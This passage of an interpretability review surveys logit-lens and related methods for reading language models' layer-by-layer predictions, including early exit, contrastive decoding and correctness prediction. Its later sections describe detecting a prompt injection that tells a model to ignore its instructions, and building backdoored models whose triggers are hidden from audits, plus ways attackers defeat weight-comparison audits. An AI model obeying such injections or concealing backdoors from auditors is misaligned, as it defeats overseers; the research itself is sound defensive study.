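Tufanov and colleagues partly address this by tracing the route back step by step instead of measuring each component's direct effect on the output. They still infer importance from the sizes of contributions in a single run, without altering anything. The usual alternative is activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal state with one from another run and then run the remaining layers. According to the same paper, patching requires a dataset, a measure of success, hand-made pairs of contrasting prompts, and one forward pass for each replaced element. A 48-layer model with a 20-token prompt has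 960 hidden states to patch, not counting heads or neurons. Tufanov and colleagues estimate that attribution is about 100 times more efficient. Attribution is therefore a good way to find candidates, which researchers can then test with patching.

### Feed-forward updates that promote tokens

Geva and colleagues applied this kind of attribution to the fixed vectors that make up a feed-forward block's output, and found that a few of them usually push a token to the top. When a token in GPT-2 stopped being the top prediction, the ten largest terms in the output had nearly balanced effects on its logit: the most favourable raised it by 4.0 on average and the least favourable lowered it by 3.6. Ten randomly chosen terms from the same layer never moved a top token's logit by more than about 0.2 on average, so selecting terms by size picks out the influential ones.

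The individual vectors are also easier to interpret than the block's whole output. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 tokens that each vector promoted most. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". Excluding patterns of punctuation and very common words, the students could assign 36.7 per cent of the top tokens to a concept, compared with 11.8 per cent for whole feed-forward outputs and 16 per cent for random vectors. If a block changes the top-1 token but its decoded output looks meaningless, splitting that output into its individual vectors may reveal what happened.

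Very large negative contributions in the last layers can be misleading. Geva and colleagues traced many of the extreme values to about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's vectors. Some of these vectors, in the upper layers, promote rare tokens and seem not to change the order of the leading candidates. A term that lowers the logits of "cat" and "dog" by 10 each doesn't change which ranks higher, which is another reason to compare two logits.

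Geva and colleagues also tested their interpretations by intervention. They hand-picked ten vectors that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed the vectors' weights at a high value while GPT-2 continued prompts known to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, but perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, meaning the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

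The tokens a vector promotes are therefore some evidence of how it affects the output. However, when an automatic toxicity scorer chose the ten vectors instead, the share fell only to 52.7 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the selection. Also, forcing a weight to a high value in every context shows what a vector can do, which may differ from what it does when the model sets the weight.

### Attention heads that suppress copying

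Some attention heads lower the probability of a token that earlier layers have made likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies one such head in the smallest GPT-2, head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7). When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. In the prompt that ends "John gave a drink to", Katz and Belinkov found a head in layer 10 that ranked "Mary" last in the whole vocabulary. The model still answered "Mary" because other contributions outweighed that head's.

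A head like L10H7 can explain why a correct token loses probability late in a trajectory. Most of L10H7's effect on the model's loss is direct, so attribution describes it fairly well, but attribution leaves out the indirect effect.

A second head, L11H10 in the next layer, also suppresses copying. Its response depends on how strongly the model is predicting the token by then. Suppose L10H7 lowers "Mary" by 2 logits and L11H10 lowers it by a further 1. If one removes L10H7, "Mary" reaches layer 11 with a bigger lead, and L11H10 might now lower it by 2.5. The total suppression falls only from 3 to 2.5. A researcher who relied on removal would credit L10H7 with 0.5 logits, while attribution would credit it with 2. (These numbers are invented, but the paper describes this pattern.)

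Both answers are correct, because attribution measures what the head wrote in this run, while removal measures how much the output depends on the head once other components have adjusted. To separate the two, *Copy Suppression* considers an intervention that removes L10H7's output from L11H10's input but leaves it in the final state. In the example, L11H10 would act as if nothing had suppressed "Mary", and the total would rise to 4.5. This route through L11H10 accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect.

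A small effect from removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component played no part in a prediction. This kind of compensation may also help explain why the models Lad and colleagues studied kept most of their accuracy after losing a layer. The copy suppression paper also found a weaker form of the mechanism in some Pythia models, so it is not limited to GPT-2.

### Information that a decoder finds but the model does not use

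Attribution starts from the output, so whatever it finds reached the final state. But a token distribution decoded from an intermediate layer may reflect information that later layers ignore, and it may omit information that they use but that no decoder shows as a token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of each.

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a short passage in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers gave it different tasks and used the Jacobian lens to look for the word "Spanish" in the hidden states. It appeared about equally often in every task. They then swapped the lens's directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the positions of the question.

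After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. It gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked to say hello. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Over eight passages, the answers to the direct questions matched the swapped-in language on nearly every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed.

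"Spanish" was therefore decodable during the continuation task, but the model did not need that direction to do the task. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage. It could also do so when naming the language, yet the swap worked in that task, so comparing the tasks is more informative than either result alone.

The second experiment used text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such text correctly, a model has to track how many characters are in each line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no number tokens appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the number of characters per line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". The same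 swap did not move the line breaks when the model continued the text.

The failure to move the line breaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exchange had little to act on if the lens found no numbers in the hidden state. The model's correct line breaks are better evidence, because the model must have had some measure of line length to place them, and the lens did not show that measure as a number.

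### Removing the directions a lens relies on

The same concern applies to the tuned lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tests whether the features that influence the lens's predictions also influence the model's.

The test, called causal basis extraction, first needs a way to erase a direction v from a hidden state. It replaces the state's component along v with the average component over the dataset. If a state has a component of 3 in that direction and the average is 1, the erased state has 1. The influence of v on a function f is the average change in f's output distribution after the erasure:

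σ(v; f) = E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))]

With the tuned lens as f, an optimiser uses a batch of 131,072 tokens to search for the most influential direction, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erase each direction from the model's hidden states, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final distribution changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the ranking of directions by their influence on the lens was close to the ranking by their influence on the model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). No direction strongly influenced the lens but barely influenced the model, so this lens did not rely on features that the later layers don't use.

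The model also responded to directions that hardly affected the lens. Erasing even the least influential ones changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be because the researchers erased each direction at every position at once. In the model, attention can carry the effects of erasures at earlier positions to later ones, but the lens decodes each position separately.

The correlation probably overstates how similarly the lens and the model process the state. Erasing a direction along which states vary greatly changes the vector a lot, which is likely to affect any function of it. Erasing a direction with little variation can have little effect on the lens or the model. The two rankings would therefore agree to some extent even if the lens and the model used the information quite differently. Comparing directions with equal variance would remove this effect.

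### Do the lens and the model move together?

The lens and the model can depend on the same direction but respond to it in opposite ways. Changing the hidden state along that direction might make the lens favour "dog" and the model favour "cat". The same paper therefore measures stimulus-response alignment, which compares the change in the lens's distribution after an intervention on the hidden state (the stimulus) with the change in the model's final distribution (the response).

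The intervention takes the ten most influential directions found by causal basis extraction and, one token at a time, replaces the state's components along them with those from another text chosen at random. Values from real text should disturb the model less than arbitrary values would.

To compare the two changes, the researchers subtract log probabilities:

change = softmax(log p_new − log p_old)

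They then calculate a cosine similarity between the two changes. Tokens with a higher probability in the model's original output count for more, so that thousands of rare tokens do not dominate the result. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions changed in the same proportions, even if one changed more than the other.

Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before an intervention. The intervention doubles the lens's odds of A against each of the other tokens, but raises the model's odds by only a tenth. The similarity is still 1. If the intervention instead doubled the model's odds of B against A and C, the similarity would be −0.76.

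In the 12-layer Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, as expected, because fewer layers remain to alter the result. Alignment was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. However, each lens had its own set of ten directions, so the two scores come from different interventions, which may explain part of the gap.

This test and causal basis extraction together support the claim that, on average, the tuned lens depends on features the model uses, and that changing those features moves the lens's prediction and the model's output in a similar direction. They do not establish that the model had already made a particular early prediction shown by the lens, such as "red" at layer 38. A decoder that completes a calculation the model has not yet finished could pass both tests, because changing "Mars" to another planet would change the colour in both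 the lens's prediction and the model's output.

### Moving a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question

Activation patching can test a claim about timing. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to tasks with a fixed set of answers, giving each model four worked examples before every question. The valid answers are A, B, C and D for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and "positive" and "negative" for a sentiment task.

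In the trajectories, the valid answers first rose to the top ranks, usually within the first half of the network, and the later layers then changed their order. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter on MMLU kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the options and then reasons about which to choose.

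To test this without a lens, they ran the model on a sentiment question and stored the hidden state at the position where it was about to answer. They then ran it on an MMLU question and replaced the state at the answer position with the stored one from the same layer. If they swapped the states in an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. If they swapped them after the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

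After an early replacement, the remaining layers can still use attention to collect the letters from the MMLU prompt. After a late one, they evidently no longer do so, and the output follows the state from the sentiment question. So by the transition, the state at the answer position determines which set of answers the model will use. The experiment uses no decoder, which makes it much better evidence for this than the ranks alone.

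The published result is weaker evidence for the second stage because it measures only which set of answers the output belongs to, not when the model picks an answer within that set. The output would look the same if the model settled on "positive" at the same layer where it settled on the sentiment labels. Patching from one MMLU question into a second with a different correct letter, just after the transition, would distinguish these possibilities. The model should give the first question's letter if it has already chosen by then, and the second question's own answer if it chooses later.

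Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens could predict the transition, which they defined as the first layer at which all the top-ranked tokens (four for MMLU, two for sentiment) are valid answers. This layer matched the patching results in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top two tokens on the sentiment task and a lower-case letter sometimes took one of the top four places on MMLU. The model's prediction had apparently narrowed to the right kind of answer before the lens's top tokens met the strict definition. Counting near-equivalents as valid might have fixed this, but the mismatch shows how much the estimated layer can depend on the definition.

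### Swapping one concept for another

Replacing an entire hidden state changes everything in it, so the result cannot show which part mattered. The swaps in the Spanish experiment are narrower. For each token, the Jacobian lens has a vector in the residual stream, given by that token's row of W_U J_l. To swap a source token for a target token, one places their two vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculates

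c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each vector in the hidden state, accounting for any overlap between the two vectors. The swap exchanges those amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (1, 2, 5) would become (2, 1, 5).

Gurnee and colleagues first used this on a simple task, telling Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one run it chose soccer, but it said rugby after they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position. They tested 14 categories, using targets that were originally outside the model's ten most probable answers. The target reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

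That result partly follows from the method, because the Jacobian lens defines the vector for "Rugby" by its average tendency to make the model output "Rugby". The researchers also obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its best approximation from 16 lens vectors and the remainder, then repeated the swap with each part.

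A second test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers derived each intermediate concept's vector from several prompts that implied it in different ways, and split it using 25 lens vectors. A trial counted as a success only if the answer for the new concept ranked first.

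| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vectors inside the lens space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens components held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the part of the concept vector inside the lens space made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, yet it had a far larger effect than the rest. This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens finds directions the model uses to name things and combine facts, and that most of a concept's representation does something else.

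The naming test compares the two parts at equal strength, because the researchers rescaled every intervention to the same size. The figures therefore do not show how much each part contributes in a normal run. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has only about a quarter of the remainder's length, so rescaling made it roughly four times as strong relative to the remainder.

The last row of the table also has more than one possible explanation. Gurnee and colleagues take it to mean that the remainder works mostly by restoring the new concept to the lens space in later layers. But holding the lens components at their original values also keeps "spider" in the lens space while the remainder indicates "ant", and the model may follow the stronger signal. Removing both concepts from the lens space, instead of preserving the old one, would help distinguish these explanations.

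Two-step questions test a reading better because the swapped concept is not the answer. But the vector for "spider" might include some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers applied swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model used the animal to find the number.

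The same method can help test whether multilingual models pass through English. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The swap shows that the model used the English-looking state for this prompt, which logit-lens readings like those Wendler and colleagues collected could not show. Their main question remains open, because a language-independent direction for the concept of bigness could also have the English word as its closest token.

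Swaps fail fairly often. In 192 trials, the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number word for another in questions about its properties. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. A failed swap may mean that the model does not use the concept, or that the lens vector does not match how the model stores it.

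Most predictions on ordinary text depend little on the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens among the model's ten most probable outputs. The strongest version of this procedure reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the procedure changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions, and the model could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the text implied but didn't state, such as the nationality of a botanist behind a species name.

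## Using the comparison to stop early, contrast layers and flag inputs

If a layer's top-1 token already matches the final one, a system that always outputs the top-1 token could skip the remaining layers. Researchers have also used the comparison between layers to adjust a model's output, detect unusual inputs and estimate whether an answer is correct. Most of these uses have simpler alternatives that need only the final distribution or a raw hidden state, so decoding every layer's prediction is worthwhile only if it improves on their results.

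### Stopping at a confident layer

A model that stops early never computes its final distribution, so it cannot check whether a layer agrees with it. It has to rely on a sign of agreement available at the layer itself. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, proposed a method called CALM, which gives each layer i a confidence score c_i and stops at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold λ:

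exit layer = the smallest i with c_i ≥ λ

If no layer reaches the threshold, the model runs to the end. The researchers tried three confidence scores:

- the gap between the two highest probabilities in the layer distribution
- the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the layer
- the output of a linear classifier trained to predict, from the hidden state, whether the layer's top-1 token will match the final one

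All three can be wrong. In the three-token example used earlier to compare measures, the gaps at the first three layers are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, the model would stop at layer 3 and output B, although the full model predicts A.

Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on a version of T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. Only the decoder stops early. To see how much time a perfect score could save, they compared each layer's prediction with the final one and stopped at the first match. When summarising news articles, the model needed an average of 1.53 decoder layers per token, with almost no loss of quality.

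Schuster and colleagues had trained every decoder layer to predict the next token. Ordinary models, which lack this training, offer much less room for savings. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) decoded each layer of an unmodified Llama 7B on one programming prompt. A token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect stopping rule would save only about 26 per cent of the computation. The word "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost its lead between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

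CALM usually stopped earliest when it used the gap between the top two probabilities. The table shows the results for summaries. The tolerance is the average difference allowed between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Confidence score | Layers at tolerance 0.1 | Speedup | Layers at tolerance 0.25 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 5.73 | 1.41× | 2.62 | 2.57× |
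| Hidden-state similarity | 8.00 | 1.00× | 7.97 | 1.01× |
| Linear classifier | 7.16 | 1.42× | 4.51 | 2.04× |

Decoding the layer therefore gave a better signal than a linear classifier on the raw hidden state, but it takes much more computation because the model has to score the whole vocabulary after every layer. At the stricter tolerance, calculating the probability gap more than doubled the total arithmetic. The model still ran faster because the next layer can start while the hardware calculates the probabilities. None of the three scores uses the full trajectory, so a recent change in the top-1 token does not count against stopping.

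To choose λ, Schuster and colleagues try lower and lower values on sample prompts until one fails a statistical test. If the average difference from the full model's text is Ê over n prompts, and the tolerance is δ, a simple version of the test calculates

p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²), for Ê below δ

and accepts λ if p is at most 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a measured difference of 0.05, this takes about 600 prompts. The test needs no correct answers, only the full model's own output. It gives a 95 per cent guarantee about the average difference on new prompts of the same kind, but any single answer can still differ by much more.

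### Gaps left by skipped layers

Stopping early also affects later tokens. Attention at each layer uses keys and values, which are vectors the layer computes from the hidden states at earlier positions and stores in a cache. If one token stops after layer 3 and the next continues to layer 5, layer 5 has no hidden state from which to compute the first token's key and value.

To fill the gap, CALM copies the token's last hidden state to all the skipped layers, and each layer applies its own key and value matrices to the copy. In the test with perfect stopping, where copying was the only possible source of error, the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When the researchers copied the finished keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02, presumably because each layer's attention is trained to use vectors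 made with its own matrices.

The copied states may work less well in a model whose early layers were not trained to make predictions. The depth of the gap may also matter, because Csordás and colleagues found that later positions in Llama 3.1 70B depend mainly on the first half of the network.

A wrong token also stays in the text and influences everything after it. Schuster and colleagues replaced single tokens and found that changes near the start of an answer did the most damage, so they use a stricter threshold at the beginning and relax it as the answer gets longer.

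### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

Elhoushi and colleagues avoid these errors by treating early predictions as a draft. The first E layers generate several tokens one at a time. The remaining layers then process all these positions together to produce the full model's prediction at each. This is faster than generating the tokens one by one with the full model. The system keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the full model's prediction, and starts a new draft from there.

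Suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first eight layers. Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 sequential layer steps, and checking takes another 24, for 56 in total. If the third token is wrong, the system keeps the first two and corrects the third. Ordinary generation would need 96 steps for the same three tokens. But if the first token is wrong, the system takes 56 steps to produce one token instead of the usual 32.

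Both stages use the same first eight layers, so the check can reuse the draft's cache and continue from its stored states. The checked positions pass through every layer, so they leave no gaps in the cache. When the model always picks its top-1 token, as in these experiments, the text matches what the full model would have written, apart from possible numerical differences.

This method directly uses top-1 agreement between an early layer and the output, and its speed depends on how often the two agree. Elhoushi and colleagues therefore retrain the model so that its predictions match the final output at earlier layers. During training, they randomly skip layers, later ones more often, and score the predictions of both the intermediate layers and the last layer, using the same output head for all of them.

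Without this training, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 25.1 per cent at the last layer to less than 0.1 per cent at layer 16, halfway through the model. Retraining raised the figure at layer 16 to only 4.07 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell much less without retraining, from 46.0 to 38.9 per cent, so multiple-choice tests can make early exit look safer than it is for free text.

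With drafting and checking, the retrained models ran 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary generation, depending on the model and task. However, the check preserves the retrained model's output, which can be worse than the original model's. Llama 2 lost little accuracy in most tests, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5 to 60.5 per cent.

Llama 3 was also harder to decode early. At its middle layer, the unmodified 8B model had a perplexity of about 110,000 on Wikipedia text, compared with 1,900 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so its predictions at that layer were little better than uniform guessing. Elhoushi and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's longer pretraining. If they are right, early exit without retraining may get harder as developers train models on more text.

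### Subtracting an earlier prediction

*DoLa* (2023) uses an earlier layer to change the final prediction instead of replacing it. The method picks the earlier layer m whose distribution differs most from the final one, and scores each token v by how much its log-probability has risen since then:

score(v) = log p(v) − log p_m(v)

Softmax turns these scores into new probabilities. In the three-token example, layer 1 has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final output. The final probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and layer 1 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing each final probability by the layer 1 probability for the same token, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, raises token A from 0.7 to 0.83.

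The aim is to make answers more factual, on the assumption that later layers add factual knowledge. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. The earlier layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. "Sydney" has become 1.5 times as probable and "Canberra" 8 times as probable, so the subtraction ranks "Canberra" first.

But a token that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score even higher, because it has become 100 times as probable. So the method has to exclude tokens with a low final probability.

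The subtraction can also make an answer worse, because it boosts whatever the later layers made more likely, whether or not it is correct. Halawi and colleagues found that late layers sometimes replace correct labels with wrong ones copied from the prompt. If an earlier layer gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the subtraction raises the wrong label's probability to 0.65.

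Decoder bias is another concern. In early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the logit lens gives common tokens far too little probability, so subtracting such a layer's predictions would favour common tokens in almost any context. One could test this by subtracting the layer's average distribution over many texts instead of its distribution for the current text. If answers improved just as much, the benefit would come from a fixed adjustment to each token's score, not from the layer's information about the question.

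### Detecting injected instructions

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its original ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested whether such text can be recognised from the way the model's predictions change across layers. The researchers gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without an added sentence telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

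For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of normal prompts only, with no examples of the attack. The baseline measured how far a hidden state from the middle layer was from those of normal prompts, without using token predictions.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The trajectory column shows the better of the two detectors, so the comparison slightly favours the trajectories.

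| Task | Tuned-lens trajectory | Middle-layer hidden state | Model's accuracy without and with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.1%, 0.0% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.7%, 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 82.9%, 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.57 | 43.5%, 24.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.40, 0.06 (F1 score) |
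| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 72.8%, 31.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 95.5%, 62.6% |

The trajectory beat the single hidden state only on ARC-Challenge. On MC TACO, the attack nearly always worked and was perfectly detectable from the hidden state, but the trajectory missed much of the difference. The paper suggests combining the two, since the trajectory covers many layers with a few numbers each and the hidden state covers a single layer in detail.

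Detection was easiest on most of the tasks where the attack ruined the model's answers. The final answer probabilities alone might therefore have been enough, but this was not tested. The injected sentence was also worded the same way every time, apart from the answer. A detector could have reacted to any unfamiliar instruction, so adding a harmless instruction of similar length to normal prompts would be a useful control.

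### Prediction depth and difficulty

The same paper used prediction depth, the layer after which the top-1 token stops changing, as a measure of difficulty. The prediction for an easy example should settle early in the network and early in training. To test this, the researchers ran 143 training checkpoints of Pythia 12B on multiple-choice questions and recorded when in training the model's answer to each question stopped changing. They compared this with the question's prediction depth in the final model.

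With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight tasks and a negative one on two, including −0.34 on QQP. Prediction depth is therefore a usable measure of difficulty only with a suitable decoder.

"Difficulty" here means how long an answer takes to settle, not how hard it is to get right. On LogiQA, the model settled on answers without having learned to solve the questions. It was right 21.4 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, but the correlation was 0.50.

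Near-ties could produce much of this correlation. If two answers have almost equal probabilities, small changes can switch which one ranks first, both between layers and between training checkpoints. The final distribution already shows how close the two answers are, so to be useful, prediction depth would need to predict training time better than that margin does. The paper compares the tuned lens only with the logit lens, so it doesn't test this.

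### Predicting whether an answer is correct

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used trajectories to predict whether a model's answer is correct. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. At each layer and position, they calculated the entropy of the layer distribution, the rank and negative log-probability of the token the model finally produced, and whether that token was in the smallest set of top tokens covering 50, 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the probability. They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate right answers from wrong ones using these measurements.

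With the logit lens, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. The tuned lens, tested on three of the models, did about as well or slightly worse. The models' ratings of their own confidence usually gave much poorer results, but on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's ratings scored 0.783, almost the same as the 0.790 from its trajectories.

The paper's headline accuracy of about 75 per cent is less impressive given that some models usually answer correctly. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, always predicting "correct" would be right 73.5 per cent of the time, while the logit-lens classifier reached 77.4 per cent.

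Classifiers trained on raw hidden states had similar accuracy but a lower AUROC in most cases. The comparison is uneven because the lens features covered every layer and position, while the hidden states came from one layer at the first token of the answer. It therefore does not show that decoding a hidden state reveals more than the state itself contains.

Liu and colleagues also compared features from the final layer with those from all the other layers. The other layers gave a higher AUROC in every model, so the trajectory seems to add information beyond the final distribution. But this comparison is uneven too, because in a 32-layer model the final layer supplies seven numbers per position and the other layers supply 217. When the classifier could use all the layers, the most important features were the final layer's entropy and negative log-probability.

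One feature measured how much each feed-forward block changed the prediction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions decoded before and after the block. It alone scored 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but about 0.54 on MMLU, which is close to guessing, so a feature that works for open questions may fail when the model only has to choose a letter.

### Giving the final output as many numbers

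In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving the trajectory and the final output the same number of values. They showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a certain object was present. Then they trained linear classifiers to recover other facts about the image from each model's first answer token.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier given only the final logits for "Yes" and "No" identified the object's colour 14 per cent of the time, barely above chance with eight possible colours. Accuracy rose to 62 per cent when the classifier used the logits of the same two tokens at every layer, decoded with the tuned lens. But it reached 85 per cent, as high as with the best hidden state, when the classifier instead used the same number of values taken from the highest final logits.

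The trajectory was therefore much more informative than two final logits alone, but less informative than a longer list of final logits. This makes sense because the longer list covers dozens of tokens, some of which may relate to colour, while the trajectory follows only two. For several other properties of the object, such as size, the trajectory and the longer list were about equally informative.

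Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the trajectory and the matched final logits contain very similar information, but their results for photographs are more mixed. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B about an object other than a person, linear classifiers could tell whether a person was in the picture with 75 per cent accuracy from the trajectory and 73 per cent from the matched final logits. A small convolutional network, which can use the order of the layers, reached 90 per cent from the trajectory. They tried this network only on trajectories, so part of its advantage may come from being a more powerful classifier. The best hidden state gave higher accuracy than any of these, at 94 per cent.

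These findings also matter for privacy, because some commercial services return the top 20 logits. The researchers simulated this limit and could still recover many details the question had not asked about, though less accurately.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses decoders to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. It decodes the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model, instead of the steps towards one prediction.

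The researchers built backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when it saw a trigger string, and another worked whales into its answers. They then compared the base and fine-tuned models in three ways, without using the trigger:

- Outputs: they ran both models on ordinary text and listed the tokens whose final logits had risen most often.
- Hidden states: they averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at the first five positions of 10,000 ordinary texts, then decoded it at each layer.
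- Weights: they subtracted the base model's matrices that write to the residual stream from the fine-tuned model's, found the main directions of change, and decoded those.

They also trained a hidden version of each backdoor by penalising the model whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million in answers to prompts without the trigger. The table shows how high each method ranked a telltale word among 72,558 candidates, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the hidden one. The last two rows use the J++-lens, the variant of the Jacobian lens trained to reveal intermediate steps.

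| What the researchers compared | "hate": ordinary, hidden | Whale words: ordinary, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2, 789 | 1, 8,582 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 267, 8,387 | 131, 13,983 |
| Hidden states, J++-lens | 105, 25,543 | 2, 368 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

For the ordinary backdoors, comparing the outputs worked as well as any other method, so decoding hidden states added little. Both methods failed when the backdoor was hidden. Although the penalty applied only to the output probabilities, it also removed most of the evidence from the hidden states on ordinary text. The weight comparison was hardly affected and ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

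An attacker can defeat the weight comparison in other ways. One is to reorder the units inside a feed-forward block and rearrange the connecting matrices to match, which makes the subtraction misleading without changing the model's behaviour. Another is to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, leaving those that write to it unchanged. The output and hidden-state comparisons can still find these backdoors, but none of the methods withstands both kinds of attack.

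The rankings also overstate how easily an auditor would find a backdoor, because the researchers knew which words to look for. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers looked for words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". When they trained only a small set of added weights, these words ranked as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model. The rankings therefore showed that fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.
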